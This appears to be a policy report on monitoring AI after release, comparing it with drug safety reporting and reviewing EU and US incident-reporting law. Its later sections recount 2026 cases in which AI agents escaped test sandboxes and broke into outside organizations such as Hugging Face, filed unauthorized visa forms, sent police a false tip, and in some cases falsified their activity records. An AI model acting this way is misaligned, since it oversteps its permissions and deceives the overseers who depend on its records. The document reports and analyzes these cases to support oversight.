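4. Experts read the individual cases. They check whether the reaction stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug, and whether it returned if the patient took it again. They then rate the link on a scale that includes "certain", "possible" and "unlikely".
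5. Researchers test the signal in a separate study, using health records or sometimes a new trial.
6. If the risk is real, the regulator and the company change the label, restrict who may take the drug, or withdraw it.

The third step has to work without a denominator, because a database of reports leaves out people who took the drug and felt fine. Analysts often compare reports with other reports instead. To apply this to chatbots, suppose an agency collects complaints about them and wants to know whether Chatbot A is unusually likely to tell people to stop taking their medication.

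| | Reports about stopping medication | All other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | a = 40 | b = 960 |
| All other chatbots | c = 100 | d = 9,900 |

The proportional reporting ratio divides the share of Chatbot A's reports that concern this problem by the same share for all the other chatbots:

PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)] = (40/1,000) / (100/10,000) = 4

Evans, Waller and Davis, who described the method in 2001, required a ratio of at least 2, at least three cases, and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. Chance alone would produce a chi-squared that high less than one time in 20. The invented example easily passes, with a chi-squared of about 65. The researchers applied these rules to 15 newly marketed drugs in Britain and got 481 signals. Of these, 70 percent were reactions doctors already knew about, 13 percent were probably symptoms of the disease the drug was treating, and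 17 percent needed further investigation.

A ratio of 4 does not mean that Chatbot A is four times as dangerous. More of its users may be ill, so medication comes up more often. The ratio can also change when the chatbot's behavior does not. If a newspaper article about the problem prompted 60 more people to report old conversations, the ratio would rise to 9.4. An outage could hide a real problem by bringing in 3,000 complaints about lost chats. Medication would then make up only 40 of Chatbot A's 4,000 reports, and the ratio would fall to 1.

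Something similar happened with dabigatran, a blood thinner that went on sale in the United States in 2010. The FDA soon received many reports of serious bleeding. Doctors had prescribed the older blood thinner, warfarin, for decades and knew that it caused bleeding, so they had less reason to report bleeding in patients who took it. The FDA used a pilot version of Sentinel, its system for searching health records, to check whether dabigatran really caused more bleeding than warfarin. Insurers and hospital networks keep their own records in a common format. The FDA sends them a program to run, and they return mostly counts. Because the records show both prescriptions and hospital visits, the agency can calculate bleeding rates without waiting for anyone to report.

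In a first comparison that did not adjust for differences between the two groups of patients, new users of warfarin had bleeding in the brain or gut 1.8 to 2.6 times as often as new users of dabigatran. A later FDA study of more than 134,000 older patients found that dabigatran caused less bleeding in the brain than warfarin but more in the gut. The reports had pointed to a real problem but greatly exaggerated how much worse the new drug was.

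### How much goes unreported

Hazell and Shakir measured under-reporting in a 2006 review of 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study compared the number of reports with a fuller count of reactions, for example from hospital records. In the median study, 94 percent of reactions went unreported. Under-reporting was about as high for serious reactions, with a median of 95 percent in the hospital studies that looked at them separately.

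An agency can't correct for underreporting by multiplying its reports by a fixed number. In the middle half of the studies, the unreported share ranged from 82 to 98 percent. Across that range, 60 reports of a reaction could correspond to between about 330 and 3,000 actual cases.

Making reports compulsory does not ensure that people file them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites evidence of low compliance even where the law requires reports of adverse vaccine reactions. It suggests that reporting works best for risks that companies and regulators both want to fix, or when people who report get some legal protection. In US aviation, for example, pilots who report their own mistakes to a NASA-run system get limited immunity from penalties. Gailmard and colleagues compared 11 reporting systems and recommend similar protection for AI companies that report promptly, unless they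 were willfully negligent.

### Proposals to copy the system for AI

Peter Embi proposed the term "algorithmovigilance" in 2021 for pharmacovigilance applied to health-care algorithms. Under the scheme Balendran and colleagues describe, anyone who comes into contact with a medical AI system could report an "adverse AI-system reaction". The report would describe the software version, the hardware, any other programs that influenced the result, and the events that led up to the error. Hospitals would share a vocabulary for these reports, as they do for drugs. Each system would also come with a leaflet listing its known failures by seriousness and frequency. European drug leaflets use frequencies from "very common" (at least 1 patient in 10) to "very rare" (fewer than 1 in 10,000). Such a leaflet would be useful, but reports alone can't supply the frequencies, so somebody would also have to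 measure how often people used the system.

In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai and colleagues are more concerned with what happens to the reports. Their proposal has three parts. People affected by a system report their experiences with it, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns lead to action. The administrator could be the developer, a business that uses the system, or an outside body. For a chatbot, the action might be a return to the previous version. For a medical scribe, which writes up a doctor's notes, a hospital might warn its staff that the product makes mistakes with medication schedules. (Dai and another of the authors, Irene Chen, took part in a separate study of such reports from clinicians.)

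Dai and colleagues contrast two US systems to show why combining reports matters. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must reply. This may help the customer, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that came from the complaints as a whole. Analysts use the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System to look for reactions that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. Doctors had noticed individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Analysis of the combined reports later helped show that the extra risk was concentrated in younger men. The researchers think officials could have confirmed this sooner if they had broken the reports down by age and sex from the start.

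Something like this happened informally when ChatGPT became sycophantic in April 2025. In the authors' view, likes and reposts on X acted as a crude way of combining reports, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Reddit threads from around the same time described people who had developed spiritual delusions over weeks of conversation, but no comparably decisive response followed. The authors acknowledge that the delusions were harder to fix, but they also suspect that separate personal stories were less persuasive than a flood of similar posts. Screenshots of a flattering chatbot also spread easily because they are funny, whereas many serious failures affect few people and would never go viral.

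The California report proposes a government-run system in which developers would have to report certain events and users could report voluntarily. The list of reportable events would start short, so that trivial reports did not bury the important ones, and grow as officials learned from the results. The report acknowledges that reviewing submissions is expensive. A similar US program for cyberattacks is expected to cost billions of dollars over ten years.

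One of its suggestions is that a developer could be exempt from the mandatory reports if it did enough verifiable testing before release and published a summary. The aim is to reward testing, and users could presumably still report problems, but the exemption comes close to letting a test replace monitoring. Drug law offers no such exemption, and Vioxx shows why it shouldn't. Merck had done more testing than usual before approval, and the heart attacks came to light only because it kept running trials afterward. It would be safer to reward good testing with a faster review or less paperwork and keep the duty to report.

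In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) want governments to collect information about use as well as harm. They list figures that officials could request from AI companies, such as the number of users, the amount of use in each industry and region, what people use a system for, and how often it uses tools such as a web browser. These figures would supply the missing denominators for calculating rates of harm. "Interconnected" means linking the use of a system to its effects, and linking both to a decision about what to change. Governments could start with voluntary requests, but the companies that cooperate may not be typical, so Stein and colleagues also discuss laws that would require companies to answer. They expect companies to object that the figures would reveal gaps in the market to competitors.

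The paper cautiously describes monitoring in other industries as "at least partly effective". For instance, accident investigations have sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A drug's formula stays the same while it is on sale, so reports from 1999 and 2004 can be combined. But an AI model may change several times a year. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an analysis in which even among FDA-authorized AI devices for radiology, 44.9 percent had received software updates.

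Drugs can vary too, because a factory can produce a bad batch. Drug reports therefore include a batch number, and AI reports could include a version label for the same reason. Most users don't know which version they are talking to, but the app could attach the label automatically. Regulators can detect some faulty products even when nobody has reported a defect. *An algorithm to detect unexpected increases in frequency of reports* describes a test on European drug data in which software searched for sudden rises in reported harm. The software found 8 of 13 past safety concerns, and it detected quality defects from the reported harms alone. A similar search of chatbot complaints might reveal an unannounced update. However, labels can make rare problems slower to detect, because if reports are spread over ten versions, each version has about a tenth as many.

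The FDA can also approve changes to medical devices in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the updates it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application. This works for a program that looks for strokes on brain scans, because everyone agrees on what a good result is. A plan for a general chatbot would be much harder to write, because the chatbot has no single purpose to test against. In most countries, no regulator has to approve a chatbot before release, so the developer would also have nobody to submit the plan to.

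Reporting also depends on people noticing that something has gone wrong, which Gailmard and colleagues list among the unsolved problems of their proposal. Patients often fail to connect a symptom with a drug, but they usually know they are ill. By contrast, someone whose chatbot has confirmed a delusion may feel better than before. Dai and colleagues would let friends and family report too, which should help here.

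Medicine gets around this with health records, which is why the lack of a prescription record for AI matters so much. Sentinel could compare the two drugs without anyone first suspecting dabigatran, because the same records showed who had filled a prescription and who had later gone to the hospital. AI companies have better records than pharmacies in one respect, since they log exactly what the chatbot said and when, while a pharmacy records only that a patient picked up the pills. But the companies don't know what happened to the user next, and hospitals don't know what the chatbot said. Linking company and hospital records would show whether people who discuss suicide with a chatbot do better or worse than similar people who don't. It would also create an extremely sensitive database, so any such study should probably be limited to volunteers.

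The connection is easier to make when the AI is already used in a clinic. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a language model that advised clinicians in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. Reviewers judged that the model had made actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient visits (7.8 percent), and 67 of these ended up in the final notes. The advice also fully removed an existing risk in 118 visits. A later randomized trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how many treatments had failed after 14 days, and no serious harm that the investigators attributed to the system. As with dabigatran, the first findings were alarming and a controlled comparison was more reassuring, although 14 days is a short time. No red-teaming exercise or collection of complaints could have produced the results of either the review or the trial.

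Finally, the cause of harm is harder to establish with AI than with drugs. A doctor can stop a drug and see whether the rash goes away. If a lonely person stops using a chatbot and feels better, it could be because of a new job or a new friend. AI has an advantage in testing whether the software produced a bad answer, because an engineer can replay a conversation a thousand times, while nobody would give a patient the same dangerous drug that often. Balendran and colleagues recommend such reproducibility tests, along with removing one component at a time to find out which one caused the error. These tests work only if the company still has the old version of the software and the full conversation, including anything the system had stored about the user. Even then, they explain only the answer, and someone still has to find out whether it caused the harm.

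### What happened when regulators tried it with AI

The FDA has collected reports about AI medical devices for more than a decade. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they recurred. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* counted 215 reports in it between 2015 and 2019 about products that consist only of software, out of 5.1 million for all devices.

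*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, about 91 percent of which described malfunctions. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) searched the same database for 691 devices and found only 489 reports, which concerned 36 of them. The two studies used different lists of devices, and the reports are so concentrated in a few products that including or leaving out a single one can change the total by hundreds.

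In the larger data set, 319 reports fell under the product code for a machine that identifies microbes and 275 under the code for a blood glucose monitor, which together make up 63 percent of the total. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98 percent of the reports, compared with about 85 percent for devices without AI. The 98 percent figure can't be right if their breakdown by product code is correct, because the four largest codes contain only 82 percent. The reports are very concentrated either way, but the comparison with other devices is less certain.

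Nobody knows how often people used each device, and the manufacturers of these two products may have been more diligent about reporting, so the products aren't necessarily the most dangerous. Some users of the glucose monitor had also made mistakes, such as using expired test strips. A heart monitoring platform had only two reports, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people.

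Many reports also lack the details needed to investigate them. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, 32 percent lacked a date, and 30 percent lacked the reporter's occupation. The data set lists two deaths, but in each case the family either said the device was not involved or gave no sign that it was. In another case, the manufacturer reported an injury after a system for analyzing blood flow to the heart missed a patient's disease, then found that a human analyst had made the mistake. A simple count of reports would include all three cases as harm from AI.

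The most serious gap concerns failures that can't be seen in any single patient's case. If a program says that a patient has an 80 percent chance of a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the program isn't necessarily wrong, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives the same 80 percent to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly wrong, but you can see this only by looking at all 100 together, and each report to the FDA covers one event. Babic and colleagues also found no way to report that a device had become less accurate as its patients changed. And if doctors find a program useless and start to ignore it, the rules don't require anyone to report that.

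One proposal is for manufacturers to update the FDA every three months on changes in training data, conditions of use, and performance across patient groups. This would shift some of the work from waiting for complaints to measuring accuracy, which is probably the better method for many AI devices. Few manufacturers seem ready for it. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites a finding that only 9 percent of FDA-registered AI health tools have a plan for surveillance after release.

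Recalls offer a rough check on how much the reports catch. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43 by August 2024, typically about 15 months after authorization. They searched MAUDE and the safety notices published by regulators in 18 European countries, and found nothing for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Lin and colleagues similarly found no adverse event on record for 26 of 40 recalled devices. The manufacturers may have found many of these faults themselves before anyone was hurt, which would be a success for their own monitoring. But a regulator that relied on the public reports would have had no warning about more than half of the devices that needed correcting.

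Reports still carried some information. Of the 77 devices that appeared in at least one of the two sources, manufacturers recalled 27 percent, compared with 2.7 percent of the rest. Part of this gap is circular, because companies often announce a correction through a European safety notice.

Ren and colleagues also checked whether testing before authorization made recalls less likely. Manufacturers recalled 2.6 percent of the devices that had a clinical performance study and 7.8 percent of those without one. The gap shrank once the researchers adjusted for other differences between the devices. For a typical radiology device with no safety reports, they estimated a 3.7 percent chance of recall within a year if it had a clinical study and 4.9 percent if it didn't, but these estimates were so uncertain that the true difference could be zero.

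## What must companies report after release, and did the rules work in 2026?

American drug companies have had to report adverse reactions since 1962. Developers of the most capable AI models got comparable duties only recently. The first real test of those duties came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google were testing got into the systems of real organizations. None of these events clearly met a US state's threshold for a mandatory report, and the public learned of most of them in other ways.

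### What the rules require

Articles 72 and 73 of the European Union's AI Act cover high-risk systems, meaning AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring or medical devices. Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A code of practice that developers can choose to sign adds detail to the rules for these models. In the United States, the main rules are two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

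| Rule | Who has the duty | What they must do | To whom and by when | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Keep collecting and analyzing data about the system after it goes on sale | A continuing duty with no reporting deadline | From December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, and sometimes the organizations using them | Report serious incidents | National authorities, within 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days otherwise | The same dates |
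| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Track and report serious incidents | The EU's AI Office, "without undue delay" | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
| EU code of practice, Measure 3.5 | Developers of those models that have signed, including OpenAI and Anthropic | Keep monitoring the model after release | A continuing duty with no reporting deadline | Now, for those that have signed |
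| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier (most capable) models | Report critical safety incidents | The governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Report critical safety incidents | State authorities, within 72 hours | From the start of 2027 |

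An amendment postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The August date for general-purpose models comes from Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Illinois has passed a law with the same starting date and deadline as New York's, according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026).

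A great deal depends on what counts as an incident. Under the EU Act, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's definition is much narrower. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* lists the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53:

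- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such deception.

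"Catastrophic" here means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill. New York has adopted the same definition of an incident. If a chatbot talked one person out of seeing a doctor and that person died, probably neither state would require a report. The EU definition is more likely to cover that case because it includes deaths that an AI system causes indirectly.

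The public would learn little even if companies complied fully. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* notes that EU reports go to different authorities, which have no mandate to combine or publish them. In California, both developers and members of the public can submit reports, according to the bill text published by the law firm Sidley, but the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Another law firm, O'Melveny, puts the maximum penalty for large developers at $1 million per violation.

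None of these rules lets a company skip reporting because it ran a one-off test. They also lack the exemption for well-tested models that the California report on frontier AI suggested in 2025. The EU's two monitoring provisions require developers to gather data by both internal and external methods, and a public exercise could presumably supply some of it. But neither provision specifies how to analyze the data, so a company could easily comply while monitoring badly.

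California comes closest to accepting a one-off test, because its law is mostly about disclosure. A developer has to explain whether and how it assesses catastrophic risk, but the law sets no particular standard for doing so, according to the Assembly's analysis, so a developer could describe a single weekend of red teaming. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models, normally every three months, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains. Developers must still report incidents, but the 15-day deadline runs from when they discover the incident, so a company that doesn't look for incidents would have none to report.

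### Agents that left their tests

The most serious known case began with an internal test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. The company had turned off the safeguards that normally stop them from doing so. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models were supposed to stay inside a closed environment, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test answers. About 700 agents took part, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

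Reporters and researchers have linked OpenAI's agents to other events. In May, agents targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, and outside researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI says that its agents did harmless tasks there and that it couldn't confirm the allegation. Agents also used a German-language website as an improvised message board. Another agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system.

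Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic explained that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In October, the company disclosed that a model assigned to fill in a practice copy of a US government form had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website after the practice copy failed to load. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. Anthropic also disclosed that a model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

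Meta disclosed that one of its models had breached an outside company during security testing. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies, apparently treating them as part of its test. The table shows who noticed or revealed the main events and how long that took.

| Event | Who noticed or revealed it | How long it took | Did a law require disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which stopped the intrusion itself | OpenAI traced it to its own test days later | Not in California, and lawyers disagree about the EU |
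| OpenAI and RubyGems | Outside security researchers | About four months | Unclear in the EU, where OpenAI filed no report |
| OpenAI and the Australian portal | OpenAI | A month from discovery to telling the government | Not clearly under any US state law |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | Anthropic disclosed four incidents | Disclosures ran from July 30 to September 9 | Not in California |
| Anthropic and the visa forms | Anthropic | One form dated from May and 19 from August. Anthropic found them in late September and told the department on October 8 | Not clearly under any US state law |
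| Anthropic and the police tip | Anthropic | Sent in July, detected in late September, reported to police in early October | Not clearly under any US state law |
| Meta | Meta | Public by early August | Not in California |
| Google | Google confirmed it after The Wall Street Journal asked | Nearly two months before the public heard | Not clearly under any US state law |

A reporting deadline would have shortened some of these delays more than others. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Philadelphia police complained of a delay of roughly two months. Most of that time passed before Anthropic had detected the tip, so a 72-hour deadline starting at discovery would have brought the news forward by perhaps a week. A deadline would have helped in the Australian case, where OpenAI already knew about the breach but took a month to tell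 the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Fischer and Presta report that the company later apologized, saying it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of finishing its investigation first.

These events are stronger evidence for incident tracking than for reading more of customers' conversations, because a victim and some outside researchers noticed things that the developer had missed or not disclosed. They also show the value of going back through old logs, since Anthropic found the visa forms and the police tip weeks or months after its models had sent them. But the events happened while companies were developing and testing models, in the Hugging Face case with safeguards turned off, so they don't show how often an agent used at work does anything similar.

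Many researchers at the leading AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). Nobody can check that estimate without the companies' records.

A public exercise would probably not have found these failures either. Contestants try to make a model misbehave, but these models misbehaved without anyone trying to make them. One had just been given a form to practice on. Contests also tend, sensibly, to use simulated tools, but these failures began when a model that was meant to be in a simulation reached something real.

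### Why California received no report

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Most of the law's definition of a reportable incident requires death or injury, and nobody had died or been injured. Mission Local reports that the law didn't cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta either.

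KQED and Mission Local add that SB 53 excludes incidents that happen during evaluations. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* describes a narrower exclusion, which covers deception only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behaviour". OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, and the outside investigators found that some agents had falsified parts of their activity records. An official could therefore have asked whether the falsification was reportable deception. The state would still have had to show a material increase in the risk of a catastrophe, which is hard for a break-in at a company that hosts software.

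OpenAI now wants a stricter law. According to Goryachev (2026), in *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53*, the company asked on August 22 for monitoring of models during training and evaluation as well as after deployment. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* also describes the request. Monitoring before deployment would address the gap that the summer exposed, because a law that starts with a product's release will miss an agent that does damage earlier.

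### What happened in Europe

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, the only one of its known incidents for which Euractiv found a formal report. It filed nothing about RubyGems or the German website. Euractiv suggests the company may be reading the duty to report "serious incidents" narrowly.

OpenAI may not have had to report even the Hugging Face breach. Fischer and Presta point out that the breach killed or injured nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure, and arguably caused no serious harm to property. The European Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but it isn't binding. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers this incident reportable but says future ones may not be.

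Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers models that are still in testing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Gianmarco Gori, who describes the Act as product legislation built around concepts such as "placing on the market". Such a law is hard to apply to a model that has never been on the market, even one that has broken into a real company. The Commission replies that developers must assess and reduce serious risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run, long before release.

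Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office had decided that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. It asked about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

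Since August the office has also been able to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer could respond that it had shut the model down and was using another. Pandit thinks regulators should say what safeguards they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer fixes the problem.

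The EU rules led to one notification and gave officials a basis for asking further questions, which is more than California's rules did. But security researchers and reporters uncovered the May events, not the EU rules.

### Washington's demand for immediate disclosure

The visa applications prompted the strongest response from the US government. On October 9, leaders of the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for advanced AI.) *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement, which calls the process "not optional" but doesn't mention any penalty for a company that fails to disclose an incident.

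The statement's legal force is doubtful. The administration cites a memorandum of understanding with the leading laboratories, and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, have signed a White House accord that commits them to several layers of controls and audits. But at the end of November, Fischer and Presta wrote that federal law still did not clearly require companies to report breakouts. Hoefer reports that the task force had put a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a reporting process.

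The statement also leaves "incidents" undefined. On October 16, NIST, NSA and CISA, the agencies responsible for technical standards, signals intelligence and civilian cybersecurity, published a more careful definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The guidance defines a "control incident" as a significant "uninstructed" action by an agent that breaches its operator's limits or security measures, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A near miss is an event that stopped short of this but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

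"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act. If someone hijacks an agent with a hidden instruction, the guidance doesn't treat the agent's action as the primary cause of a control incident. Most of what contestants find in public exercises would therefore fall outside the definition, while the Hugging Face breach and the visa forms fit it well. Under this definition, OpenAI would have had something to report even if no one had been hurt.

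The ten practices are voluntary and intended mainly for organizations that train or evaluate capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, although they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. They cover the whole course of an incident:

1. Before an incident, a company limits what its agents can reach, rehearses its response, and sets up a channel through which outsiders can report a problem.
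2. It watches for unexpected activity and checks that its monitors work.
3. When something goes wrong, it preserves the evidence and stops the agents.
4. It confirms that its containment is sound before restarting them.
5. It coordinates with those affected, notifies the government and shares information with the public.

The agencies want companies to red-team their own control measures, using both people and AI, before relying on them. In this scheme, red teaming checks whether the monitoring works and doesn't replace it.

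The guidance also warns against relying only on AI systems to watch other AI systems. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, president of the evaluation nonprofit METR, told Congress that companies do almost exactly this when they test models, because people can't read so much data. Any required human review would therefore have to be selective, perhaps covering the most suspicious sessions and a random sample of the rest.

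### Who should investigate

After an accident, a company's own report tends to be weakest on what its managers knew and whether they acted soon enough, which were also the hardest questions about Vioxx. OpenAI did more than any law required by publishing a technical report on the Hugging Face breach and letting two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. But Mission Local reports that the investigators' access covered only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and repaired the problem.

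*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research organization GovAI, uses this case to argue for mandatory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It acknowledges that the voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons but says their limited scope left important questions unanswered. EU law doesn't require an outside investigation or require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry, so another company could repeat OpenAI's mistake without a chance to learn from it.

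GovAI also recommends that governments:

- extend reporting to near misses, and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
- require more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something
- specify which data developers must preserve
- make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons with other companies

The recommendation on identifying agents would have helped Hugging Face, which knew it was under attack but not that the attacker was OpenAI's test. The last recommendation addresses the weakness of public exercises, which is that their organizers have rarely published any record of repairs. Investigations are also of limited use if nobody checks the repairs.

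California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual audits by outsiders. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face breach. Newsom had argued that the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it focused on only the largest models. An annual audit might have missed a breach that developed over a few weeks, although auditors could have asked beforehand whether the company would notice one.

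Independence also depends partly on who does the work. Critics cited by Johnson ask why AI companies depend on a few little-known nonprofits when established security firms specialize in investigating break-ins. Such firms may know less than the nonprofits about why a model acted as it did, so a serious investigation probably needs both kinds of expertise. Investigators also need a right of access that the company can't narrow.

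### The case against broad duties

A spokesperson for California's emergency office defended its high threshold, telling Mission Local that the law isn't meant to force companies to report every cybersecurity incident. If the researchers' guess about the summer is right, a broad rule could have produced hundreds or thousands of reports in a few months. If there were 1,000 and each took an official two days to examine, they would take one person more than eight years of work, and the few important reports might be delayed along with the trivial ones.

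Near misses make this worse, since an agent that keeps trying things it shouldn't can produce many of them. Reporting also burdens companies. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes that automated monitors already generate many alerts that people have to sort through. Keeping more logs for investigators also means storing more private data.

These are good arguments for grading incidents by severity, but they give less support to a threshold as high as California's. A state could require immediate notice whenever an agent enters an outsider's system and accept periodic summaries of everything else. California already receives summaries of internal risk assessments, so its officials know the approach. The federal guidance leaves a common severity scale for future work, and until one exists, each company will decide for itself which incidents are serious.

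Security is a more difficult objection. A useful report explains how an agent got out, which could help an attacker if the report leaked before the developer had fixed the flaw. The law firm DWT (2025) notes that SB 53 directs state agencies to consider the risks to trade secrets and public safety when they handle reports. But a confidential report doesn't help other developers or a victim who hasn't heard about it. Hugging Face needed to know who had attacked it, while the public could have waited for the technical details. The federal practices separate these audiences, with one practice each for affected parties, the government and the public.

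Companies also worry that a candid report could be used against them in court. Hoefer observes that an account of what failed and what engineers knew at the time would be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. The concern is realistic, and a lawyer might reasonably advise the next company to write down as little as possible. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that California's attorney general is investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and that the company faces a lawsuit it calls meritless.

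GovAI proposes trying out safe harbors, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly, much as US aviation does for pilots. If courts can't use a report against the company, engineers can write frankly. But if the safe harbor also removes liability for the breach, victims may have no remedy, and the company has less reason to prevent another one. Existing law is already fairly lenient. Fischer and Presta note that the main US computer crime statute requires proof of intentional access, which is hard to show when an AI agent acted on its own.

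## Can repeated public testing do what a single event cannot?

Much of the case against public exercises is that they end. Organizers could respond by repeating them or keeping them open. If an exercise never closed, someone who found a way past an agent's safeguards could report it right away instead of waiting for the next conference.

### Standing contests

A standing contest would keep its challenges open all year and add new models as developers release them. Gray Swan has come closest by following its 2025 agent contest with another large one.

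The main advantage of keeping a contest open is speed, since contestants can try a new attack as soon as it starts to spread. Separate scheduled events help less. In GPT-4o's first year, an annual event would have tested only one of its versions.

Repeating an event improves estimates of the failure rate less than one might hope. By the rule of three, ten equally large events with no failures would cut the upper bound on the failure rate to a tenth of the bound from one event, but only if all ten tested the same version of the model. If the developer changes the model between events, the organizers can't pool the results without assuming that the changes made no difference, and whether they did is what the organizers wanted to find out. The participants are also still contestants rather than ordinary users.

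The sponsors who pay for contests decide what to reward. In August 2025, OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for flaws in two models it had just released for download, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. It asked for flaws that nobody had reported before. Weedon (2025) objected in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* that it was unclear which flaws OpenAI already knew about and whether it had dealt with them. A contest that pays only for new flaws provides little evidence about whether old ones remain, and monitoring has to cover both.

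### Bounties for bad behavior

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reporting flaws in a product. Software companies have long used bounties to find security holes. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, a summary of a 2025 paper, Longpre and Appel observe that AI developers often limit their bounties to security too. They want developers to pay for safety flaws as well. Under a security-only bounty, a researcher might be paid for gaining access to another customer's chat history but not for showing that the chatbot encourages delusions.

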